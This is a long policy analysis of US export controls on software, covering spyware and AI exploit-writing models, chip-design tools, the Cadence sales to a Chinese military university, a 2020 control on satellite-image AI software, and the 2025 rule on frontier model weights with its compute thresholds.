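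*Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) observes that controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods. Commercial spyware should be one of the easier kinds of software to control. Phone makers keep fixing the flaws it depends on, so a customer needs a steady supply of new exploits, and usually servers and support. A government can cut these off even after the customer has a copy of the program. The main obstacle has been that exporting governments often approved of the customers. In March 2026, the *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026) was still explaining how countries that support an international code of practice on commercial hacking tools could apply export controls to these products.

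### AI systems that find and exploit flaws

BIS wrote its guidance on these entries in 2022, before AI models could do much of this work. The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 because of their cyber abilities, and one of its two legal grounds was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That section concerns emerging technologies in general.

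4D004 probably does not cover a general AI model, even one that writes excellent exploits, because its wording requires software to be specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, and a general model is designed for many purposes. A company that adapted such a model into a dedicated hacking agent would find it much harder to argue that the entry does not apply. The exploits that either system produced would not be on the list. A detailed explanation of how to develop an exploit could fall under 4E001.c, unless it went to someone responsible for fixing the flaw.

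Hosted access makes the controls harder to apply. BIS told penetration testers that running their software for a foreign client from a server in the United States is not an export, and that the EAR do not control hacking as a service. By the same reasoning, a foreign customer who directs an AI agent on an American server has not received the agent. But the customer may receive the agent's written explanation of a new exploit. Whether that explanation is exempt depends on what the customer intends to do with it, and the company running the model may have no evidence of that intent beyond what the customer says.

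## Chip-design software

Chip designers depend on their software suppliers even more than spyware buyers depend on sellers for new exploits. In 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added design tools for one kind of transistor to its control list. In May 2025 it suddenly required licences for most chip-design software going to China, then withdrew the requirement within six weeks.

### What the software does

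A leading processor has tens of billions of transistors, too many for people to draw, so engineers write code that describes how data should move between the chip's registers, which store the data between clock ticks. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns this description into logic gates, decides where each gate goes, routes the wires and distributes the clock signal. It also checks that signals arrive on time and that the chip does not use too much power. The result is a layout file, usually in GDSII format, that a factory uses to make the masks for printing the circuit.

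GIXtools' *US lets China buy semiconductor design software again* names Synopsys, Cadence and Germany's Siemens as the three leading suppliers. Together they have about three-quarters of the world market. Siemens entered the business in 2017 by buying Mentor Graphics, an Oregon company, so the EAR apply to much of its software too.

The three leading vendors dominate partly because each manufacturing process has its own rules. A foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, gives designers a process design kit that describes its transistors and how to lay them out. For years before a new process is ready, the foundry works with the big vendors to make sure their tools handle the kit correctly. A design fault that goes unnoticed until the finished chip comes back can cost tens of millions of dollars and cause a delay of several months. Few chip companies will take that risk to save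 money on a newcomer's tool, so newcomers struggle to get the experience they need. The leading vendors have also bought many of the start-ups that might have challenged them.

### The gate-all-around entry

A gate switches the current through a transistor on and off. In the FinFET, the standard design for advanced chips in the 2010s, the gate covers three sides of the channel, a thin fin of silicon. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely, which gives better control of the current and allows smaller transistors. BIS's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) describes this design as key to chips at 3 nanometres and below.

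The Wassenaar states agreed to control software for such chips in December 2021. BIS published the American version, entry 3D006, the following August, and it took effect in October. A tool has to meet two conditions to be covered:

- It is specially designed for developing circuits with gate-all-around transistors.
- It is also specially designed either to take a design from the register description to the layout file, or to optimise power or timing.

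Entry 3D006 requires a licence for exports to China and many other countries, but not to most close allies. It does not cover tools made for designing with FinFETs or older transistors, however advanced the chip. In May 2025 the Chinese company Xiaomi unveiled a 3-nanometre phone chip, which the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes with FinFETs. Designing such a chip does not require a tool covered by the entry.

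Vendors do not usually write a separate program for each kind of transistor. BIS acknowledged that design tools differ in what they can do rather than in the type of chip they are for, and that it can be hard to tell whether a tool is "specially designed". A vendor could argue that a wire-routing program it has sold for every kind of chip is released from the control, while a module it wrote for gate-all-around circuits is not. BIS had published the control before it knew exactly which software it wanted to stop, so it asked the industry which features suit a tool to these circuits, and suggested candidates such as features for routing, clock distribution and heat.

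This was still a fairly careful approach. Other governments had agreed to the same text, companies had 30 days to comment, and the entry took effect only after 60 days. The control also cost the vendors little at first, because Samsung had started making gate-all-around chips only that June and no Chinese factory could make them.

### The rules of December 2024

BIS next controlled design software by its use. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires a licence for any design software subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that someone will use it to design an "advanced-node" chip for production in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies to software that simulates how a factory builds a transistor. BIS called this a clarification of an existing rule, but it covers many tools that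 3D006 does not, because the definition of advanced-node logic chips includes those with FinFETs.

The rule depends on what the seller knows or has reason to know. This is less of a weakness for chip-design software than for most software, because a customer that wants help using a Chinese foundry's design kit has told the seller where it plans to make the chip.

BIS also created two new list entries, 3D992 and 3D993. According to Blank Rome (2024), they cover certain design software and are aimed mainly at China. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* highlights software for advanced packaging, which joins several chips in one unit. Makers of AI chips use this packaging to put processors next to fast memory. At the same time, BIS added Empyrean, the leading Chinese supplier of design software, to the Entity List.

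### The letters of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 BIS sent "is informed" letters to Cadence and Siemens, and on 29 May it sent one to Synopsys. The letters required a licence for design software and technology going to China, whatever kind of chip the customer was designing. According to Wccftech's *Trump Administration Removes Chip Design Software Restrictions On China*, Synopsys's chief executive had just denied on a call with investors that the company had received a letter, and the company had kept its forecast for the year. Synopsys then suspended its forecasts for the quarter and the year (Synopsys, 2025).

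The letters were broad enough to cover general electronics classes for which most Chinese customers had previously needed no licence. In *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*, Hemmelgarn (2025) later announced that Siemens had restored access to software in class 3D991 and technology in class 3E991, which are both such classes. The table compares the three approaches for a sale to a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List.

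| What the customer is designing | 2022 entry | December 2024 end-use rule | May 2025 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gate-all-around chip, with a tool made for the purpose | Licence | Licence if the seller knows the chip will be made in China | Licence already needed |
| A 7-nanometre FinFET chip, to be made in China | Free | Licence if the seller knows | Licence |
| The same chip, to be made in Taiwan | Free | Free | Licence |
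| A simple controller for a washing machine | Free | Free | Licence |

Synopsys earned about 16 per cent of its revenue, nearly $1 billion, in China in its 2024 financial year, and Cadence earned about 12 per cent, or some $550 million. In September 2025 Synopsys reported a weak quarter, and its shares fell by about a third in a day. It blamed the results partly on the restrictions, which had disrupted the start of new designs in China, and partly on trouble at a large foundry customer and some of its own product decisions, so the letters account for only part of the fall.

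Shares in Empyrean and a smaller Chinese rival, Primarius, jumped when news of the letters broke, as investors expected Chinese suppliers to gain. But Empyrean's revenue in 2024 was about $170 million, against $6.1 billion for Synopsys, and Empyrean was much stronger in analogue circuits and display panels than in advanced processors. Chinese designers could not have changed suppliers in six weeks. A slower effect is more plausible, because a company that has lost access once has a reason to test a domestic tool, even a worse one, before it loses access again.

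On 2 July Synopsys (2025) announced that BIS had withdrawn the restrictions with immediate effect. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Cadence was also restoring its customers' access. The withdrawal was part of a trade deal. China had restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets in cars and weapons. In June it agreed to approve these exports again, while the United States lifted the measures it had taken in response. These included licence requirements for ethane, a raw material for plastics, which suggests that the measures were meant mainly as leverage.

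The letters may have worked as leverage, but they were too broad as a security boundary. They stopped sales of tools for ordinary chips, and BIS dropped them without any change in what those tools could do. The gate-all-around entry stayed in force throughout. The Commerce Department sent another such letter to Anthropic in June 2026.

### How a listed university bought Cadence's tools

In late July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break the export rules. The customer was China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university that had also used shell companies to buy Intel processors after BIS added it to the Entity List in February 2015.

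The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) sets out the facts that Cadence admitted. Since at least 2002, Cadence had sold to a "Central South CAD Center" (CSCC), whose recorded address was 54 Beiya Road in Changsha. NUDT's campus included 54 Deya Road. Staff of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary installed hardware on the campus and emailed software licence keys to NUDT addresses. In May 2015, the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to write NUDT only in Chinese characters.

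Cadence had one export-control officer until 2019, and some of the sales staff hid the connection from colleagues. Commissions gave them a reason to keep the account. In 2020, almost half of one salesperson's pay may have come from commission on sales to CSCC.

A compliance review in 2020 found no public record that CSCC existed, and Cadence ended the relationship that September. Cadence then let CSCC transfer its contracts to Phytium, a chip company that worked closely with the university. Cadence had checked that Phytium was a separate legal entity and obtained a written promise that no listed organisation would use the tools. But a salesperson listed the same NUDT professor as the contact for both accounts, and a colleague described the two as "the same customer". Cadence stopped supplying Phytium in March 2021, days before BIS put it on the Entity List.

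The plea agreement lists 56 illegal exports, worth about $45 million, while the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* gives at least 59. The software was classified as 3D991 or EAR99, so Cadence could have sold it to most Chinese companies without a licence, and the exports were illegal only because of who received them. In November 2021 BIS sent Cadence an "is informed" letter that required licences for CSCC alone. The 2025 letter used the same legal device to cover a whole country.

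NUDT got its tools by a route the rule prohibited, so this was smuggling rather than a gap in the boundary. Cadence had most of the evidence in its own records all along, in the email addresses, delivery sites and accounts on its download portal. A government trying to trace copies of a gun file has no comparable records.

### Licence keys, updates and piracy

A design tool typically must get permission from a licence server each time it starts. The vendor supplies the server with a key that is tied to a particular machine, lists the tools the customer has paid for and has an expiry date. Synopsys's licences usually last about three years. A vendor can therefore end a customer's legal use of software already on the customer's computers by not sending another key.

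In December 2024, BIS amended the EAR to give a software key the same classification as the software it unlocks, whether it is a first key or a renewal. If a customer joins the Entity List halfway through a contract, the vendor needs a licence to send the next key, even if the customer has had the program for years. A key that arrived before the listing can keep working until it expires, so a cut-off may take a long time to have its full effect. This is one reason to doubt GIXtools' claim that the six-week ban of 2025 had threatened to cripple Chinese chip design, though a permanent ban might well have done so.

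The law firm Thompson Hine thinks the provision on keys may also cover some software that customers use as a hosted service. If so, a vendor could not avoid the provision by keeping the program on its own servers and giving customers only a login. That reading would fit poorly with BIS's view that cloud computing is a service outside the EAR.

A vendor can also limit its customers by withholding updates. A foundry revises its design kit many times as a process matures, and the vendor revises its tools to match. A customer without updates can still design for the processes its version supports, but falls behind with each new one. It also loses the help of the vendor's engineers when a large design fails its checks.

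Piracy weakens the first hold much more than the second. People have long shared design tools with forged keys or with the licence check removed, and not only in China. In 2017 Synopsys sued Ubiquiti, an American maker of network equipment, alleging that it had run Synopsys tools with counterfeit keys. A pirated copy may be good enough for a university course, or for a military laboratory that needs a few chips on an older process. It is much less useful for designing a new processor for the most advanced foundries, because that work requires current tools and outside help.

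NUDT's behaviour fits this. It could probably have found pirated software, yet it spent years buying from Cadence under another name. The case does not prove that pirated tools were inadequate, because some of what NUDT bought was hardware for testing designs, which nobody can copy. But in October 2020, after Cadence cut CSCC off, the head of CSCC complained to a senior Cadence executive, which is some evidence that it lacked a good substitute.

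A developer has no comparable control over its model weights. Anyone who steals them can run the model at full capability on any suitable chips with a free framework, and the weights lose value only as better models appear.

### Changes in 2026

BIS seems not to have changed the design-software entries in 2026, although President Trump threatened in October 2025 to control "critical software" generally. Morrison Foerster lists no change to them in the rule of November 2026. That rule affects Chinese chip designers later, when they need a factory to make their chips.

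Foundries and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The November rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the US government has not approved or authorised the chip's designer, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), this gives the government oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries. A Chinese company can still buy a FinFET tool to design an AI chip for production in Taiwan, but it may be unable to get the chip made. Officials have less need to restrict general design tools if they can stop foundries from making the few chips that worry them.

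The vendors are still investing in China. In September 2026 Synopsys and OpenAI announced a joint model, GPT-Synopsys, to automate chip design. Synopsys is exploring work with Chinese AI laboratories on similar tools for the Chinese market, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026). 3D006 would probably not cover an AI assistant for ordinary design work, but it could cover one that Synopsys built specially to lay out gate-all-around circuits. IT之家 also notes a widespread view that AI could eventually replace the vendors' software. If Chinese laboratories developed such a replacement themselves, the United States could no longer rely on the small group of suppliers on which all of these controls depend.

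## The first US attempts to control AI software

AI software never had a small group of suppliers like this. By 2018, when US officials first considered controlling it, universities and companies in many countries were publishing their methods, and anyone could download the main frameworks for free. BIS made two attempts before it turned to model weights. In November 2018 it asked for comments on a list that named whole fields of AI research, and in January 2020 it controlled a single kind of program for analysing satellite images.

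### Section 1758 and the list of fields

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018, amid concern that rivals were putting American commercial technology to military use. Section 1758, codified as section 4817 of the US Code, authorises the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that older rules do not cover. Officials must first consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread abroad. If they impose a control, they must require a licence at least for embargoed countries, including those under only an arms embargo, such as China. They must also ask other governments to adopt the same control. The section also allows "interim controls", a power the Department cited in June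 2026 when it restricted two Anthropic models.

BIS's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) began the search for emerging technologies to control by listing 14 categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. The AI category had eleven subcategories, including neural networks, computer vision and natural language processing. Some subcategories included ordinary software. "Planning" included scheduling and game playing, so it covered chess programs, and "expert systems" included teaching software. It was odd to call machine translation or expert systems emerging, since researchers had demonstrated the first in the 1950s and companies had sold the second since the 1980s.

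BIS proposed to control only specific technologies within these categories, which it called "representative." It wanted help identifying those technologies before it wrote list entries for them. It also promised to leave fundamental research outside the EAR. But it did not explain which military uses concerned it, so companies had to guess how much of each field it might control.

### What universities and companies objected to

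The Department received more than 200 responses, according to *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for 'Emerging Technologies'* (Schwarber 2019). IBM had called for controls on a narrow list of emerging technologies, but it complained that many of the categories contained old, widely used technologies available around the world. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, wanted BIS to leave AI out altogether because most of its uses would be civilian.

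The Internet Association, which represented Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and others, argued in its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019) that a licence requirement often works as a ban, even when officials are willing to grant licences. Small companies lack the staff to apply, it said, and research moves too fast to wait. It also wanted BIS to exempt companies' own foreign employees from the deemed-export rule. Schwarber reports that venture capitalists had the same worry about start-ups, which often recruit abroad.

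R Street Institute's *Comments to U.S. Department of Commerce* warned against barriers to American AI platforms, naming the open-source frameworks TensorFlow and Keras as well as Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The frameworks were at less risk than this implied, because both were already public and therefore outside the EAR, and BIS had said it did not want to extend its jurisdiction.

Five associations representing the main American research universities and medical schools concentrated on the wording of any future entry. In the Council on Governmental Relations' *Comment on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Review of Controls* (2019), they asked BIS to avoid the phrase "capable for use with", which would have covered general-purpose tools much as "capable of" does in the missile rules. They also proposed that a technology should count as emerging only if nobody abroad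 was developing it. They presented their standards as a summary of the Act, but the Act only requires officials to consider foreign development. Laboratories in China, Canada and Britain were working on neural networks in 2019, so this test would have ruled out nearly every control on AI.

The most useful comment for later policy came from Jason Matheny, then director of a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. Matheny (2019), in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, argued that AI software is a poor target for controls because it is hard to define legally and easy to copy or steal. He thought that listing all the algorithms, architectures, weights and datasets involved would be impractical, and that a vague term would lead careful researchers to share too little while less scrupulous ones exploited the vagueness. He did, however, support narrow controls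 on products that authoritarian governments could misuse, such as tools for censorship or mass surveillance. He also recommended controlling the equipment for making AI chips, which is expensive, hard to copy and made in only a few countries.

Matheny also advised against controlling chips, arguing that China would replace them with its own. He cited the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer as evidence. This was a weak example because its builders had probably chosen Chinese processors before the US denied Intel a license to export Xeon chips.

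### What became of the AI categories

BIS never turned the list into a set of controls on AI fields. The table gives the outcome for each subcategory by late 2026.

| Subcategory in 2018 | What followed |
|---|---|
| AI chipsets | Controls on advanced chips from October 2022 |
| AI cloud technologies | A rule on remote use of large chip clusters, November 2026 |
| Computer vision | A temporary control on one kind of satellite-image software, January 2020 |
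| Neural networks and deep learning | No control on the field; the satellite-image control covered one use |
| Natural language processing | Apparently no entry of its own |
| Speech and audio processing | Apparently none |
| Audio and video manipulation, such as deepfakes | Apparently none |
| Reinforcement learning | Apparently none |
| Evolutionary and genetic computation | Apparently none |
| Expert systems | Apparently none |
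| Planning | Apparently none |

The 2025 entry for model weights, 4E091, could cover a large language model based on the computing used to train it rather than its field. In the rest of the list of 14 categories, BIS again made the most progress on products that a few companies make. It used section 1758 in 2022 to control software for designing gate-all-around chips, and in September 2024 it controlled quantum computers and their components.

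Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, attributes the small number of controls on AI software to the hostile response to the notice. The response probably mattered, because courts usually defer to the government on exports, as she shows, so commenting on a rule before it takes effect is often a company's best chance to change it. But BIS did not always follow the commenters' advice, since it later controlled AI chips. The Act's test of whether a control would limit the technology's spread may explain more, because a control is much more likely to limit the spread of a chip than of an algorithm that is already in textbooks.

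### The satellite-image control

On 6 January 2020 BIS published what the law firm Akin Gump called the first dual-use control explicitly for a kind of AI software. *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) created entry 0D521 and immediately required a licence to export the software to any country except Canada. The only licence exception covered some exports by or to the US government.

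The entry applied to geospatial software specially designed to train a "deep convolutional neural network" to analyse images and point clouds automatically. A convolutional network passes small filters over an image and learns to combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects. A point cloud is a set of points with coordinates, such as a laser scanner produces. The program also had to meet four further conditions, all of them at once. Suppose that an analyst wants to find a certain missile launcher in satellite images:

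1. The program must have a graphical interface with which the user picks out objects to make positive and negative samples. The analyst draws boxes around launchers, and then around lorries and sheds that might be mistaken for them.
2. It must make the positive samples more alike by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation. It might resize the launchers, even out their colours and turn them all to face north.
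3. It must train the network to detect the object from the two sets of samples.
4. It must then use the trained network to find the object in other images, by matching its "rotational pattern" with that of the positive samples. This should let it recognise a launcher parked at any angle.

A package that did all this for both images and point clouds needed a licence, but many tools that did only part of the job did not, as the table shows. Several of these tools were also outside the EAR because they had been published.

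| Program | Condition that it fails | Covered by 0D521? |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow or PyTorch | Made for general use, with no interface for picking out objects | No |
| LabelImg, a free program for drawing boxes around objects | Trains nothing | No |
| A finished ship detector with no training tools | The user cannot add samples or train it | No |
| A similar package made for medical scans | The images are not geospatial | Probably not |
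| A research network that allows for rotation, with no interface | No way to pick out samples on screen | No |
| A package that learns to find objects in a car's laser scans | Possibly none | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because BIS did not define "geospatial". Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) noted that some readers would limit the word to data from satellites and aircraft, while others might apply it to farm sensors, rooftop security cameras or a phone video with location data. The firm also asked whether "rotational pattern" meant only that a program could compare an object seen from different angles, which many image-recognition programs can do.

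SPIE's *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences* made similar complaints on behalf of the society's members, who work in optics. SPIE worried that officials might apply the words about rotation to two published network designs, RotEqNet and Harmonic Networks. That seems unlikely, because a design alone has no graphical interface. Mapping software for self-driving cars was a more reasonable concern, because it can involve both images and point clouds. Neither SPIE nor Akin Gump named a product that met all four conditions.

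An essay for CFR, the American foreign-policy think tank, criticised the entry for containing no numbers and noted that it might not cover the same code when used on medical images. The criticism is fair, although numerical limits have problems too, as the old computer limits showed. Because the entry listed a program's features but set no standard for how well it worked, a clumsy program with all four features needed a licence, while a much better detector that lacked one of them did not.

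A developer could also have avoided the entry fairly easily. One way was to sell the labelling tool and the training program separately, although officials might have treated two programs made to work together as one. Another was to change the second step, which reduced variation among the samples by rotating them all to the same orientation. Developers often increase the variation instead, training a network on many rotated copies so that it learns to recognise the object at any angle.

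BIS wrote no companion entry for technology. Under 0D521, an American engineer therefore needed a licence to send such a program to a foreign company, but not to explain how to build one. The deemed-export rule applied to source code. Akin Gump noted that an employer would need a licence to release the code to a foreign employee in the United States, even if that employee had written it.

The entry could also affect investment, because a company that makes controlled technology may face a review when it takes foreign money. An analysis on JD Supra, a site for law-firm publications, advised companies developing this kind of software to consult lawyers before seeking foreign investors.

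### A three-year classification

0D521 belonged to a series of temporary entries BIS created in 2012 for items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage but fit no existing entry. Akin Gump explains that officials usually find such items when a company asks how the government classifies its product. That would explain why 0D521 reads like a description of one particular program, although BIS did not name one.

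A temporary entry lasts for one year. BIS can renew it twice if the government has proposed the same control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the relevant international group. After three years it can continue only if a senior Commerce official decides that an extension is in the national interest and publishes the decision. Otherwise the item either moves to a permanent entry or becomes EAR99.

A temporary entry could take effect at once, while section 1758 required a proposed rule and public comment first. Akin Gump suspected that BIS chose the temporary entry for this reason.

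BIS renewed the entry for a year in *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) and for another year, until 6 January 2023, in *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). The United States had sent its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement on time, but the members did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time to discuss the proposal in 2021.

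The control on satellite-image software appears to have lapsed after three years, although the entry was still in the regulations in June 2026. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the table of temporary entries, still listed 6 January 2023 as the date on which the software would become EAR99, and BIS had not amended the table since January 2022. BIS evidently leaves old entries in place, since the same table includes an epoxy for hiding components from X-rays, with an expiry date in November 2016.

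The rule probably required few licences while it was in force. BIS did not expect it to add much to the paperwork exporters already filed, including licence applications. The rule's 2022 renewal gives no figures for applications or refusals and does not mention enforcement.

The entry was well drawn in that it did not cover general tools. BIS did not widen it to frameworks, other uses of computer vision or the know-how behind the program, though each offered a way around it. But this is weak evidence that a narrow boundary can hold, because the entry covered so little that few companies had a reason to test it. SPIE thought countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement might already have better software than the entry described. If they did, a foreign buyer could have got what it needed without an American licence, and officials would have gained little by renewing the control a third time.

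## The 2025 US rule on model weights

The 2020 satellite-image entry described, step by step, what one program did. BIS's next control on AI software, entry 4E091, applied to models regardless of their purpose. Published in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, it covered the weights of any closed model trained with more than a set amount of computing. It is the only entry for model weights that the United States has put on its control list. Officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce it, and they removed it in November 2026. Its text is still the fullest statement American officials have given of the limits a control on AI models should have.

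### What the entry covered

Entry 4E091 controlled the "parameters", or weights, of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic. A developer would need to run about 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three months at 40 per cent of their top speed to reach 10^26.

BIS also explained how to count the operations used in training. When a simple network processes one item of data, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Calculating how to adjust the weight takes about four more. Training therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of items of data. For a language model, the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, N is the number it uses. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, but collecting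 and selecting the data does not.

BIS called the amount of computing used in training a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures. Developers decide how much computing to use before training starts, so a company could tell whether the entry would cover its model before the model existed, much as a manufacturer could once calculate a computer's MTOPS rating without switching it on. BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already on servers around the world and foreign developers were offering them too. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make threatening activities, such as developing weapons, significantly easier.

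The entry did not cover weights that a developer had published. It also let people fine-tune published models up to a limit, and it stopped controlling closed models once published ones had caught up with them, though that exemption was oddly worded.

### Who could receive the weights

The rule required a licence for every destination, including Canada and Britain. BIS would have started from a presumption of refusal if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 listed allies. The list included Japan, Germany and Taiwan but not Poland, Israel or India. BIS justified this by the harm a single leak could do, since a terrorist group that obtained the weights could keep the model's full abilities permanently and pass copies on.

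Licence exception AIA ("artificial intelligence authorization") removed the licence requirement for companies from the listed countries. They could hold the weights anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, if the data centre met security conditions. These included vetting staff, having an outside assessor certify the site each year, and keeping the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data.

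The recipient also had to limit how fast information could leave through each interface. If an interface was fast enough to leak all the weights within six months, the recipient could offer access only through a narrow, secured programming interface. For a 1,000-gigabyte model, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes, or some twenty pages of plain text, a second.

BIS waived the deemed-export requirement for permanent employees of companies from the listed countries, so a Chinese engineer permanently employed by an American laboratory could work on the weights without a licence. Without the waiver, this requirement would probably have been the entry's largest daily burden on American developers.

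BIS's new foreign direct product rule also covered models trained abroad on advanced chips subject to the EAR, such as Nvidia's. A French company that trained a large closed model on these chips in Paris would have needed an American licence to send it to a Brazilian customer, even if it had later fine-tuned or compressed the model on other chips. A Chinese laboratory sending such a model's weights from Beijing to Jakarta would also have needed a licence, though BIS had little means of making it apply for one.

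### Why BIS left code and hosted access alone

BIS wrote no separate entry for a model's architecture, its training code or the know-how behind them. It noted that much of this was public or could be reverse engineered, and argued that a rival who obtained the code would still have no working model. To train weights, the rival would need thousands of advanced chips, which BIS was already controlling. By this reasoning, controls on weights and chips could stop a rival from copying or training a powerful model, without requiring licenses for code.

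The argument depends on the chip controls, since secret methods could still help a rival that already has the chips. BIS seems to have known this, because it wrote that "proprietary algorithmic advances" let closed developers get more capability from the same amount of computing. The security conditions for data centres also put proprietary training techniques in the same top category of protection as the weights, but BIS required only that certain data centres guard these techniques.

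BIS put no new limits on access to models through applications or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send questions to a model and receive answers. It wanted foreign customers to get the economic benefits of American models while the weights stayed in secure places. It also noted that developers build in safeguards against dangerous requests, and that someone who has the weights can remove these safeguards more easily.

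Leaving API access uncontrolled was also consistent with BIS's earlier positions. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS took a similar view of software on an American server, as long as foreign users could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

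The rule allowed for later limits on API access. Foreign data centres with BIS's approval could offer it unless the government put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

The rule was stricter on cloud companies that rent out chips for training. If such a company trained a model above the threshold for a customer from outside the listed countries, it would normally hand over the weights at the end. BIS warned that this created a "substantial risk" of an illegal export, for which the cloud company might be held partly responsible. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes the warning as, in effect, a restriction on training services for Chinese companies. BIS thus used a control on model weights to restrict a service that its older rules did not cover.

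### Three worked examples

The entry covered a closed model only if training it took at least 10^26 operations. The training also had to take at least as many operations as someone using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best published model.

Suppose an American company trains a closed model with 300 billion weights on 60 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × 300 billion × 60 trillion operations, or 1.08 × 10^26. If F is 8 × 10^25, the entry covers the model, and the table gives the results for different recipients.

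| Recipient | Result |
|---|---|
| The company's own data centre in Japan | Exception AIA, if the site is secure |
| A German company's laboratory in Brazil | Exception AIA, if the site is secure |
| A Brazilian company, even at its office in Germany | Licence, with refusal presumed |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | Licence, with refusal presumed |
| A Brazilian company that uses the model through an API | No licence |
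| Anyone, once the developer has published the weights | No licence |

**A fine-tuned open model.** A start-up downloads the best published model, which took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, adds 2.2 × 10^25 operations and keeps the result secret. The total is 1.02 × 10^26, just over the threshold. But the entry did not cover a model derived from a published one unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of F, whichever was higher. If F is again 8 × 10^25, 25 per cent of it is 2 × 10^25, so the higher limit of 2.5 × 10^25 applied and the start-up would not have needed a licence. It would have needed one if it had added 3 × 10^25 operations.

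BIS's introduction to the rule gives the fixed allowance as 2 × 10^25, a figure under which the start-up would have needed a licence. The regulatory text, which is the law, sets it at 2.5 × 10^25. The lower figure was probably a mistake, since 2.5 × 10^25 is exactly a quarter of the 10^26 threshold.

Suppose a company has a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. A rival then publishes a stronger model, and government experts conclude that matching it with published methods would take 2 × 10^26 operations. Because the closed model was trained with fewer operations than that, the entry no longer covers it. The company could rely on BIS's guidance or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS for a ruling.

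If the published methods are very efficient, matching the rival's model might take only 6 × 10^25 operations. The closed model took more than that, so it would stay under control even though anyone could download something better. This contradicts BIS's explanation that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than a free one. If F were 2 × 10^26, on the other hand, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would be released from control even if secret methods had made it much stronger than anything published. Both problems arise because the wording was based on training compute, although BIS meant to compare what models could do.

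### Computing as a measure

BIS cited evidence that more computing improves performance when the architecture is fixed. Computing predicts performance much less well across developers who use different methods. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, which came close to the leading closed models of the time. V3 used 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By BIS's formula, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

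Better training methods also weaken a fixed threshold. If they halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in January 2027. A developer could then export a model with an ability that BIS had considered dangerous two years earlier. Meanwhile, the leading companies were increasing their computing several-fold each year, so the threshold would have covered more of their products over time.

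The comparison with published models was meant to keep the rule up to date automatically, whereas officials had once raised the MTOPS limits manually. But F measures computing under the most efficient published methods, so a strong model that takes little computing to reproduce hardly raises it. BIS added that F should not fall as algorithms improved, but this would not have raised the figure for a new, efficient model.

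The threshold can reasonably be defended. BIS was trying to control the most capable models at a given time, and thought it could not control less capable ones. Companies building the most capable models usually combine the best methods with the most computing, so a threshold on computing would have caught most of their largest models. It would have worked fairly well as a first filter for choosing which models officials should examine. It was much weaker as the final test of whether a company needed a licence, especially since BIS would have presumed refusal for most of the world.

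Developers now also spend more computing after the initial training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well it does. The entry counted the operations in that training, but not the computing a model uses to answer a question. That computing can make a large difference to performance when the model works through a long chain of reasoning or tries a problem hundreds of times. The entry did not control a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however well it performed with the extra computing. Chip controls partly cover this gap, because running a model that way takes a lot of chips.

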